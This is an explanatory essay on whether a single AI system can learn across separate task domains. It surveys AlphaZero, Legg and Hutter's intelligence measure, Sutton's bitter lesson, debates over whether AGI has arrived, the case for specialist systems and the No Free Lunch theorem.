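# Will One AI System Learn Across Separate Task Domains?

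## What it would mean for one system to learn across domains

Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a human can learn how both work and imagine a great dam reinforced with a honeycomb structure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, uses this comparison in *Artificial General Intelligence* to point out that people can drive cars and do algebra, although their ancestors met no similar problems and evolution has had no time to catch up. He grants that people find it easier to learn to walk than to learn calculus, though calculus is objectively the easier problem. People can still learn a far wider range of tasks than any other animal. Whether a single AI system will have a comparable range is an open question. Such a system is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though definitions of the term vary a good deal.

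A task family is a group of tasks that share structure, such as board games, translation or grasping objects. A cognitive niche is the set of problems that an animal or system is equipped to solve. A bee's niche includes building hives and foraging, while a chess program's may include only chess.

The boundary between one task family and the next is partly a matter of judgement. GreaterWrong's *general intelligence* uses driving blue cars and driving red cars as an extreme example of closely related tasks, since anyone who can drive a blue car can drive a red one without further practice. Go lies towards the other extreme, because programs became superhuman at it without acquiring the rest of what a person can do. Most pairs of tasks that people care about, such as drafting contracts and writing software, lie somewhere in between, and much of the argument over AI is about how close they are.

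Anthropologists use "cognitive niche" in a narrower sense. John Tooby and Irven DeVore extended the biological idea of a niche, roughly an organism's role in its ecosystem, to a way of making a living unique to humans. Pinker (2010), in *The cognitive niche*, explains that other species rely on defences that change only over evolutionary time, such as speed, armour and poison, and that humans get round these within a lifetime by reasoning about cause and effect and by cooperating. A creature that can model how its environment works can occupy this niche anywhere, whatever the temperature, altitude or neighbouring species. Bees, beavers and chess programs all have cognitive niches in the broad sense, so "the human cognitive niche" is a safer name for the one Tooby and DeVore describe.

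### Four separate claims

The phrase "learns across domains" can mean any of four things, and writers on AI switch between them without noticing.

The most modest claim is breadth, meaning that one trained system performs many families of tasks. A current language model (a system that takes in text and produces more of it) shows breadth when it summarises a report and then writes computer code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey with over 100 expert contributors, says that leading systems pass professional licensing exams in both law and medicine. This breadth can be very uneven. The same survey notes that systems which answer expert questions in mathematics and science still have trouble counting the objects in a picture.

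Transfer means that training on one family of tasks changes performance on another, for better or worse. A violinist who takes up the viola starts well ahead of a beginner, whereas a squash player may bring wrist habits to tennis that must be unlearned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of models trained to predict the structure of proteins, which researchers can adapt to predict how proteins interact or where small molecules will bind to them. These tasks are fairly closely related. Transfer can also be harmful. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that tasks sharing one network can compete for its capacity or require conflicting changes to its internal settings, so that performance on each is worse than if it were trained alone. Detecting either kind of transfer requires comparing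 the system with another that missed the extra training, because a list of what a system can do doesn't show whether transfer occurred.

New-task learning means that a system learns a family of tasks it was not trained on, after its main training has ended. People do this whenever they start an unfamiliar job, and it can take them six months to work well enough to justify their salary. A deployed AI system would do it if it read the rules of a board game invented last week and then played the game well. If the game had been in its training data, playing it well would count only as breadth.

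Some definitions of AGI are based on what a system can do, and others on how well it can learn. Goldfeder and colleagues sort the definitions partly on this basis. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses a performance standard, describing AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The AI researcher François Chollet instead defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills. A model could score well on one standard and poorly on the other, which helps explain why informed people can disagree about whether AGI has already arrived.

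Learning across domains can also mean combination, where a system solves a problem by joining knowledge from two task families, neither of which is enough alone. The honeycomb dam is one example. A more ordinary one is a baker working out that the rye loaf loses money, which takes both the recipe and the accounts. GreaterWrong gives a machine example involving AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. A prank phone call in the middle of the night might have helped AlphaGo win, because a tired opponent plays worse. AlphaGo could not have thought of this, because it chose among legal Go moves and had no means of learning about anything else. To think of the call, a system would need to know that its opponent is a person, that people need sleep, and that a ringing phone wakes them.

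Breadth is the easiest of the four to observe, but a system can have it without any of the other three. A hotel night porter who works entirely from a binder of instructions might be able to restart the boiler, cash up the bar and reset the fire alarm. Nothing on the boiler page makes him better at using the till, and he can't operate a new lift that has no page. If the boiler sets off the alarm, he doesn't know that the two pages concern one problem. The manager could add pages for years, and the porter would handle more situations without getting any closer to the other three abilities.

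### How developers make a current model

Whether today's systems resemble the porter depends on how they learn. Nearly all of them are neural networks, which consist of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity influences another's. The weights start random. Training adjusts them until the network produces useful outputs, and whatever the network has learned is stored in the weights.

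Pretraining is the long first stage of training. For a language model, developers run an enormous amount of text through the network and have it predict each token (a word or a fragment of one) from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, an optimisation routine calculates which way to move every weight to reduce the error, and moves it slightly. The text contains plenty of grammar and contract law, and a network has to learn some of each to predict the text well, without anyone writing the rules into it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the variety of tasks such systems can do to the size and diversity of this data.

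Developers then fine-tune the model by continuing its training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Sometimes they leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, compares this to putting a sticky note in a cookbook. It works for small changes, but turning the cookbook into a motorcycle manual would take far too many notes.

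In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task without being given the right answer, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training routine adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A program might, for example, check whether a piece of code passes its tests. According to the podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel, AI companies are now betting heavily on automatic scoring. Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes the plan as training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of different simulated settings, in the hope that the model develops general problem-solving habits. The plan depends on transfer, meaning that what the model learns in these settings must also help it in others.

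After the company releases the model, its weights normally stop changing. Telling a chatbot that it did well doesn't change them. If the chatbot seems to remember a user a week later, that is because software stored notes and added them to the model's context, which also includes the conversation, documents and images. The model can use this context without any change to its weights. Transformer credits OpenAI's GPT-3, in 2020, with first demonstrating that a language model could learn a task this way. Some models can now take in between one and two million tokens of context at once, and two million tokens is about 25 novels. A skill learned from context lasts only as long as the relevant text remains there.

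Continuing to update a model's weights would cause its own problems. Training a network on something new tends to overwrite what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Developers can reduce it by mixing old material in with the new, but this is expensive. A model that updated itself after every conversation would also be vulnerable to users who set out to teach it something vile.

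Freezing a model's weights is a practice that researchers are trying to move beyond. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) describes an experiment by Jiajun Fan and colleagues in which a language model works out which of its 27 billion weights need changing, then adjusts them. The researchers gave the model a broken version of itself to repair, and the repairs improved with model size. Repairing a damaged ability falls short of learning a new family of tasks, so the result bears only indirectly on new-task learning.

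### AlphaZero: one algorithm, three sets of weights

A trained model consists of weights produced by a learning procedure. The procedure can be general without the trained model being general, though the two are easy to confuse. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, is a clear example because its learning procedure was very general.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, set out to learn chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from nothing except the rules. The network takes a board position *s* and returns two outputs:

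(**p**, *v*) = *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*)

Here **p** gives a probability for each possible move, *v* is an estimate of how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, and θ stands for the weights. The program plays against itself. Before each move it searches through simulated continuations, using **p** and *v* to decide which are worth pursuing, and the search yields a new set of move probabilities, **π**. Once the game is over and the result *z* is known, training adjusts θ to reduce

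*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The squared term is large when the network's prediction of the outcome was far off. The middle term is large when its move probabilities were far from those the search produced, and the last term penalizes large weights. The formula contains nothing specific to chess. The team used the same network architecture and settings for all three games, except that they scaled the exploratory randomness to the number of legal moves. They had to encode the board and the moves differently for each game.

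Training on a very large amount of hardware, AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours and the champion shogi program Elmo after less than two. In 100-game matches, the fully trained versions lost no games to Stockfish and eight to Elmo, and beat an earlier DeepMind Go program by 60 games to 40.

But Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance for each game, starting each time from random weights, so no game of chess affected the θ for Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a trained shogi network therefore cannot play Go well. The book grants that the structure shared by the three networks may contain some element of general learning. That generality would belong to the design, and none of the trained players could use it to learn another game.

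Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares cite this line of programs as evidence that some methods are more general than others. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an online page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could not even play draughts, whereas a variant of the AlphaGo algorithm broke records at chess and also excelled at Atari video games. They are right about the methods, and this generality matters because people don't have to invent a new procedure for each game. But it does not show that a single system learned to play all those games.

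A system can perform well in many domains without learning across them. Suppose an engineer combined AlphaZero's three networks, for chess, shogi and Go, in one program that picks the right network for each game. The program would play all three at superhuman level, and adding networks for translation and for recognising cats would extend it to other kinds of task. But its chess training would not have improved its Go, it could not learn draughts, and no part of it could combine two kinds of knowledge to solve one problem.

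### Three views

Yudkowsky and If Anyone Builds It argue that different tasks share enough hidden structure for a single general learner to master a huge range of them. Goldfeder and colleagues hold that limited resources favour specialists, which engineers can combine when a job needs several. Patel and others instead emphasise that today's models, though already broad, cannot keep learning once in use. The single-learner and specialist camps disagree mainly about transfer, meaning whether adding domains strengthens a system or weakens it. Patel's camp and the optimists at the AI companies disagree about whether fixed weights and a very long context can substitute for learning on the job.

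## The case for a single general learner

Two arguments lead people to expect that one AI system could learn nearly any kind of task. The first is that human achievements are so far outside anything our ancestors did that a common capacity for learning seems to be behind them. The second is that, throughout the history of AI research, general methods with more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods designed for a particular problem. Someone can accept both arguments, but they have different implications for how an AI system would become that general.

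### Memorised routes and a learned map

Yudkowsky and Soares, in If Anyone Builds It, base the common-capacity argument on cases where humans have outdone other animals by building machines. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface of the sea, but humans have flown faster and gone deeper in machines they designed.

Human ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear, so people can't have inherited the knowledge of how to build a submarine or a moon rocket and must have learned it. They also can't have inherited a separate learning mechanism for rocketry, since nothing in the past would have selected for one. Whatever they use to learn rocketry must have evolved for other purposes, and they presumably use it for many other subjects too.

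Some of this machinery is almost certainly shared, but it is less clear that it amounts to a single capacity. People might instead have a dozen older abilities, such as judging distances, keeping track of favours and following a story, which they reuse in different combinations. The entry on general intelligence at the online forum LessWrong leaves this open. It uses the term for whatever set of factors lets humans, unlike chimpanzees, learn so many domains for which they have no instinct, and warns that defining it by a mechanism would presuppose a theory.

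The LessWrong entry also separates generality from human-level performance. People evolved special aptitudes for running, throwing stones and outwitting each other. A mind without those aptitudes might be weaker than a human mind overall and still be able to learn across a very wide range of domains. By this standard, an AI system might be general even if it can't catch a ball, and beating people at a long list of particular tasks might not be enough to make it general.

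Yudkowsky and Soares advise judging a system's generality by how much it learns rather than how much it knows. Mice can learn, and are quite good at mazes, but people can learn stranger and more complicated things and are better at connecting what they learn.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of two people who have just moved to a new town to show what better learning might consist of. Alice memorises a separate sequence of turns for each place she needs to go, such as left on Third Street and left again at the second stoplight for the hardware store. Beth learns a map of the town. Alice may well be faster on her own routes, and Beth has to spend more time planning. But Beth can drive to places she has never been, avoid rush-hour traffic, and perhaps lay out the streets of another town.

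On a driving test that used only Alice's three routes, she would score at least as high as Beth. The examiner would see the difference only by closing a road or naming a new destination. This is a serious problem for anyone testing an AI system trained on much of the internet, because the tester often can't tell which tasks are new to the system.

The comparison supports the common-capacity argument less than it may seem to. All of Beth's advantages involve streets and traffic, so they show only that good learning carries over within one family of tasks. A single general learner would need something that also carries over from street maps to contract law. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people seem to have such reusable mental gears, but they don't identify any. They acknowledge that there is no mature formal theory of generality and that they can't quantify challenges and environments well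 enough to supply one. They say they wish humanity understood generality better before trying to build generally intelligent machines.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

There has been at least one serious attempt to put a number on generality. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and others, and took from them the idea of being able to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula that applies in principle to a person, a dog or a chess computer:

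Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> *V*<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

Here π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. The environment μ is a similar rule for the agent's next observation and reward. The agent isn't told its goal and has to work it out from the rewards, as a dog does from its trainer's treats. *V*<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and Legg and Hutter consider only environments where this total can't exceed 1. *E* is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate.

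*K*(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string has high complexity. The factor 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity. Σ sums the weighted rewards over all environments, and the total, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

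A toy example with two environments shows how the formula favours generalists. One is a game from Legg and Hutter that rewards the agent whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time, and the other is chess. The numbers are invented, and the complexities are far too small to be realistic.

| Environment | *K* | Weight | Specialist's expected reward | Generalist's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
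| Alternating game | 3 | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Chess | 6 | 1/64 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The specialist scores 0.1/8 + 1.0/64, or about 0.028. The generalist scores 0.6/8 + 0.4/64, or about 0.081, which is nearly three times as much, even though it plays chess poorly. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue below a very crude learner that records how much reward each action has brought after each observation, picks the best action nine times out of ten, and otherwise acts at random. The crude learner scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere, while Deep Blue can only play chess. They add that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

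The result depends heavily on the weights. If both environments in the toy case counted equally, the specialist would win by 1.1 to 1.0. Legg and Hutter defend their weighting by appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 will predict 10, even though a more complicated formula fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next. Legg and Hutter think a measure of intelligence should reward this habit on average, and giving simple environments more weight does so. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that nearly all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while an agent's score depends almost entirely on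 those at or below 100.

The choice of programming language causes a deeper problem. Program length depends on what the language has built in, so the chess environment would be very simple in a language with a ready-made command for chess. If such a language swapped the two values of *K* in the table, the specialist would score about 0.127 and the generalist 0.059, though neither had changed. Legg and Hutter had pointed out that changing the language alters *K* by no more than a fixed number of bits, but each of those bits can double or halve a weight. Hutter himself later concluded, with Leike in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), that the measure is entirely subjective.

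The score is also impossible to calculate exactly, because no program can compute *K* in general. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a workable test based on the score and acknowledged that constructing one was not straightforward.

Legg and Hutter's formula gives a definite meaning to the claim that one agent is more general than another. It doesn't explain how an agent becomes general, and because it counts only rewards, a large enough collection of specialist systems could also score well. Legg and Hutter observe that much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses, and they wonder whether people would score very highly compared with some learning algorithms.

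### The bitter lesson

The second argument for a general learner, which doesn't depend on understanding generality, comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay on 70 years of AI research. Sutton (2019) argues that general methods that can use growing amounts of computation far outperform methods based on human knowledge of a subject.

Rich Sutton's explanation is that a research project lasts only a few years, during which the available computing power seems roughly fixed. Building in expert knowledge is then one of the few ways to improve a program, and it usually helps. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and expert knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that stop it from using the extra power well. Progress levels off, and eventually somebody does better with a simpler method based on search (trying out many possibilities) or learning, both of which keep improving as computing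 power grows.

He gives four examples. The program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Go programs succeeded the same way 20 years later, with learning from self-play added. In speech recognition, programs containing knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods in the 1970s, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. Computer vision researchers used to program their systems to look for edges and simple shapes, but have since replaced those methods with neural networks.

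Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, so developers should build in only the methods for finding those contents. If he is right, programming a separate understanding of space, objects or symmetry is mostly wasted effort in the long run, and one learning method could replace all of it.

This is a strong argument for general learning methods but a weaker one for a single general system, because each of Sutton's examples ended in a program that did one job. AlphaZero likewise used one general procedure to train a separate player for each game.

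Sutton's lesson leads to a single learner only if developers also train one network on data from many domains at once. Language models meet this condition because their pretraining text covers so many subjects. On this view, enough computing power and varied enough data should produce breadth without any special discovery about intelligence.

Sutton ends "The Bitter Lesson" by asking for agents that can discover as people do, instead of ones that contain what people have discovered. This is awkward for people who cite the essay in support of language models, because a model trained on human writing has taken in an enormous amount of what people have discovered. Yudkowsky and Soares would ask whether it has also learned to discover things.

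### The claim that general intelligence is already here

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues argue that scale has already produced language models that are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. According to Erika Johnson, who wrote about the commentary for the University of California, they take general intelligence to mean breadth across fields such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, with real depth in each.

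Chen and colleagues argue largely by removing requirements that no human being meets. People make mistakes, can't do every cognitive task, and don't have to revolutionise physics to count as intelligent. Chen and colleagues then set out three levels of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation, which Alan Turing proposed as a test in 1950. Johnson mentions that in a separate study in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The middle level includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discoveries, which very few people make. Chen and colleagues judge that the leading models have reached the first two levels, and say that we credit other people with general intelligence on weaker evidence.

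They also answer a series of objections, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes several of the answers. They argue that models' lack of initiative doesn't rule out intelligence, since an oracle that spoke only when consulted could still be intelligent. They say the same about models' lack of a body, because people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio.

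Philosophers commenting at Daily Nous were divided. Daniel Story pointed out that the commentary starts from a definition based on the cognitive tasks humans can do, but later treats a requirement for bodily skills as bias in favour of humans. Tim Maudlin objected that the right behaviour is not enough to establish intelligence. In principle, he argues, a look-up table could hold a suitable reply to anything anyone might type, and nobody would call the table intelligent. He allows that such a table might not fit in the visible universe, but says this doesn't affect the conceptual point. He still counts behaviour as evidence, but thinks people should weigh it with everything else they know about a system, including how it works and where it came from. The same answers can therefore be stronger evidence of intelligence when they come from an unaided human than from a computer.

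Maudlin's table is like a night porter's binder with a page for every possible event, which leaves no unlisted problem to test him with. A real porter's binder is finite, so we can test whether he understands the building by giving him a problem that isn't in it. For the same reason, fresh olympiad problems are better evidence of understanding than questions with published answers. But they are still familiar kinds of problems, and a model may have trained on thousands like them.

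Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about language models, argues in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who say AGI has arrived confuse high scores on benchmarks, which are often easy to game, with flexibility in the real world. In a formal reply, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro accept that models are fluent across many domains and have sometimes solved open problems in mathematics, but deny that this amounts to general intelligence.

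Critics point out that children pick up a concept from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of data. In their commentary, Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who needed a single year. That is true of chess, but the one who learned in a year would probably be the better choice for a job that neither has done before. Yudkowsky and Soares's common-capacity argument is about this ability to learn new work, which Chen and colleagues set aside. Their commentary is persuasive as a case for the models' breadth, but it leaves open how well the models would take up an unfamiliar kind of work.

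### Sudden opening or steady widening

If a common capacity explains wide learning, a system that acquired enough of it should quickly become able to learn many unlike tasks, including some its developers never had in mind. If wide learning comes instead from scale and shared data, a system should become able to learn new domains more steadily, as training covers each one well enough.

Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* describes Yudkowsky's long-held view that people misjudge differences in intelligence, and that the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee is vastly larger than the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein. An AI that took ten years to get from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee might therefore take another ten to reach the level of an ordinary person, then pass Einstein the next day.

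The same essay contrasts this with historical evidence from the researcher Katja Grace. Chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. Go programs also improved fairly gradually until AlphaGo made a large jump. One explanation the essay considers is that a program can be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, and so spend years near the human average. A computer driver, for instance, might have superb reflexes but drive very badly on ice.

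Grace's evidence counts against sudden jumps in skill at a single task. It is much weaker evidence about breadth, because those chess programs were specialists throughout, and none was getting closer to learning anything else. Slate Star Codex also suggests how both pictures could be partly right. A hydrogen bomb is very hard to invent, but once it exists, making a bigger one only requires adding hydrogen. General intelligence might likewise need some critical ingredient and then grow with scale.

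The common-capacity argument doesn't require a threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that generality comes in degrees, so a shared capacity could also grow slowly. A better way to tell the two explanations apart is to look at tasks with hardly any training data. If a model improves at those along with everything else, a shared capacity is probably responsible. If it improves only where data is plentiful, scale and coverage are enough to explain its breadth.

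### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubted that any such central capacity existed. In late 2008 he and Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts about whether an AI might improve itself so quickly that it outpaced everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Much of their disagreement was about what ability consists of.

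Hanson's historical example was Douglas Engelbart, who in the 1960s set out to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated video conferencing, hypertext and the computer mouse, which was new to the audience of a thousand. Engelbart had understood the future of computing better than almost anyone, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have saved him. He argued that useful tools also depend on thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

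Yudkowsky replied that the important factor was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own resources or design. He thought this, together with the way early gains compound, explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson answered that he wasn't sure he understood the idea and didn't see why AIs should have a greater compounding advantage than human teams with tools.

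They also disagreed about Douglas Lenat, who wrote a self-improving program called EURISKO in the 1980s. Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated program of its kind, but said it lacked "insight", by which he meant the abstract knowledge that lets people find good solutions quickly. According to Hanson, writing on the blog Overcoming Bias, Lenat instead concluded that researchers overrate architecture (the design of the program) and that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Lenat therefore started Cyc, a project in which people wrote common-sense knowledge into a huge database by hand. Hanson thought this was a reasonable way to give a program enough knowledge to read and learn for itself.

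Yudkowsky replied only with a list of five of his earlier essays. Hanson took their first main point to be that being able to generate specific facts from general principles is much better than being told lots of facts. He took the second to be that words depend on hidden machinery in human minds, so a program given only the words has something like a lever detached from its machine. Hanson doubted that Lenat would disagree with either point.

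Later events counted against Cyc but supported part of Hanson's argument. In the comments under the post, a reader questioned Hanson's expectation that AIs able to use Cyc would be feasible well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing. Language models learned from ordinary writing without anyone entering facts by hand, as Sutton's lesson would suggest. But they needed an enormous amount of it, which fits Lenat's view that content was the bottleneck. Hanson and Yudkowsky would still have reason to disagree about how well a model should handle a subject that the writing barely covers. If ability is mostly accumulated content, the model should do poorly until somebody supplies more. If Yudkowsky is right, general principles it learned from other subjects should already give it some ability.

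## The case for specialists, alone or combined

Hanson doubted that ability has a central ingredient. Goldfeder and colleagues go further and deny that human beings, the usual example of general learners, are general at all. The colleagues include Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who until recently worked on AI at Meta. The group wants AI developers to stop aiming for generality and to build systems that become extremely good at particular things.

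### Human blind spots

Goldfeder and colleagues think the two reasons people have for calling human intelligence general are circular, because humans define generality by what humans do and then hold themselves up as the best example of it. The first reason is that an educated adult can do many things, such as making complicated plans, moving about and understanding what they see. The second is that humanity as a whole can train somebody for almost any job, from medicine to plumbing.

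Goldfeder and colleagues argue that evolution made people good at whatever survival depended on, and that those abilities now feel easy. Walking takes most adults no thought but is very hard for a machine, while chess is hard for people and turned out to be much easier for computers. AI researchers call this Moravec's paradox. Many people consider Magnus Carlsen the greatest chess player of all time, yet it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better than he does. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that we don't notice how bad we are at it because we compare ourselves with each other.

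The chess example shows a limit on how well people can play. It doesn't show much of a limit on what they can learn, since Carlsen learned a game that played no part in human evolution. Goldfeder and colleagues also mention echolocation, which some animals do far better than people, but some blind people do learn to find their way by clicking their tongues. If "general" means being able to learn many different tasks, both examples count slightly in favour of human generality. They count against it only if "general" also means performing each task near the best possible standard, and nothing is likely to meet that definition.

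### Why focus should win

The next step in the argument is that a learner with a fixed amount of energy has less for each task as it takes on more, and each task's share approaches zero as the number of tasks grows without limit. A rival that puts all its energy into a few tasks should do better at those.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that both nature and business favour specialists. They cite ecologists who say that a generalist organism has traits suited to various environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them. Natural selection therefore tends to favour organisms that closely fit local conditions. Competition similarly removes firms that fall below their market's standard, and customers will ignore an AI system that costs too much or makes too many mistakes in the area they care about. Their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds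 our laundry. The protein-folding AI is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which made large gains with a design and training aimed at that single problem.

The strength of this argument depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose each of ten jobs takes ten months to learn, and eight of those months are spent on material common to all ten. Ten specialists would need 100 months between them. One generalist would need eight months for the shared material and two more for each job, or 28 in total. Dividing energy between tasks is much less wasteful than the argument suggests if most of that energy goes into learning what the tasks share.

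Even so, someone who spent all 28 months on a single job would probably end up better at it than the generalist, unless extra practice had stopped helping. So Goldfeder and colleagues may well be right that a specialist will hold the record for protein folding. But the specialist in this example would also have spent eight months on the shared material, and so would have a head start on the other nine jobs. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure. Both the size of that benefit and the size of the interference they warn about have to be measured.

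They also allow an exception. A system asked to predict how proteins fold and also to fold laundry might match the protein specialist if it specialised internally, for example by sending different problems to different parts of its network. Some large models already work roughly like this. The exception makes their claim much harder to test, because if a single model did beat every specialist, they could say that it contained specialists. By allowing it, they also concede that one system might do both jobs well, which is most of what a practical person would want to know.

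They don't dispute Sutton's bitter lesson either. They agree that developers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but think the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins. The distinction is reasonable, since AlphaZero's designers gave it almost no knowledge of chess, shogi or Go beyond the rules, but trained each of its networks on a single game.

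### What they want to build

Goldfeder and colleagues propose a new goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system would have it if it could adapt to do any human task better than humans, and also to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure progress by how quickly the system acquires new skills rather than by testing every skill separately, which they say would be endless because the number of possible skills is unlimited.

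This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by generality. Both ideas concern learning rather than a fixed list of abilities, and a system that could learn to exceed people at anything people do would be an extremely broad learner. Goldfeder and colleagues differ on how to build such a system. They reject the idea of one model or architecture for everything, and point out that the brain is itself a system of systems. They expect fast adaptation to need a variety of models, including world models, which predict how a situation will change, letting a system test plans before acting.

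Their measure has some gaps. They don't settle what makes a task useful, though they say economic value or general agreement might do. How fast a system learns also depends on what it already knows. A model that has read thousands of books on bridge will learn a new variant quickly, and a tester could easily mistake this for a talent for learning card games.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues support the argument from limited resources with a mathematical result called No Free Lunch. In their summary, no single general-purpose algorithm works best for every problem. Several theorems share this name. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) sets out the two that matter most for learning from examples.

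The first, which David Wolpert proved in 1996, concerns problems where every input has one of two labels. Let *X* be a finite set of inputs and let a labelling *f* assign 0 or 1 to each of them. A learner *L* sees the correct labels for some of the inputs, the training set *S*, and guesses the rest. Write acc(*L*, *f*) for the fraction of the unseen inputs that it gets right. Then for every learner,

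(1 / 2<sup>|*X*|</sup>) Σ<sub>*f*</sub> acc(*L*, *f*) = 1/2

where the sum runs over all 2<sup>|*X*|</sup> possible labellings. If every labelling is equally likely, every learner will on average be right about half of the unseen inputs, exactly as if it had tossed a coin.

The other theorem, from a textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, concerns individual tasks rather than an average over problems. For every learner, there is some task that it will very probably do badly but that another learner would do perfectly.

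A small example shows why Wolpert's result holds. Suppose an island has red, brown and white mushrooms, and each kind is either edible or poisonous. A visitor learns that the red and brown kinds are edible. If the white kind is still equally likely to be edible or poisonous, the visitor has a 50% chance of being right about it, whatever method they use.

The table lists all eight possible islands. The copier assumes the white mushroom is like the brown one, and the contrarian assumes the opposite. The last column gives a second set of invented probabilities, for a world in which mushrooms on the same island tend to be alike.

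| Red | Brown | White | Copier | Contrarian | Probability in the orderly world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edible | Edible | Edible | Right | Wrong | 1/4 |
| Edible | Edible | Poisonous | Wrong | Right | 1/12 |
| Edible | Poisonous | Edible | Wrong | Right | 1/12 |
| Edible | Poisonous | Poisonous | Right | Wrong | 1/12 |
| Poisonous | Edible | Edible | Right | Wrong | 1/12 |
| Poisonous | Edible | Poisonous | Wrong | Right | 1/12 |
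| Poisonous | Poisonous | Edible | Wrong | Right | 1/12 |
| Poisonous | Poisonous | Poisonous | Right | Wrong | 1/4 |

With all eight islands equally likely, both methods are right four times out of eight. The same reasoning works for any number of inputs. For any unseen input, each labelling can be paired with the one that differs from it only there. The learner has seen the same evidence under both labellings, so it makes the same guess and is right for exactly one of them. In the orderly world, however, the copier is right with probability 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/4 = 2/3, and the contrarian with probability 1/3.

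### Why the theorem doesn't favour specialists

Goldblum and colleagues reply that the real world is orderly. They measure order by Kolmogorov complexity, the program length *K* from Legg and Hutter's formula. Nearly all random data is incompressible. The probability that a random string of *n* bits has a program at least *k* bits shorter than itself is no more than 2<sup>1−*k*</sup>, so fewer than one string in 500,000 can be compressed by even 20 bits. Real datasets, however, can usually be compressed a great deal. Wolpert's theorem assumes that all labellings are equally likely, so almost all the cases it covers have no pattern to learn.

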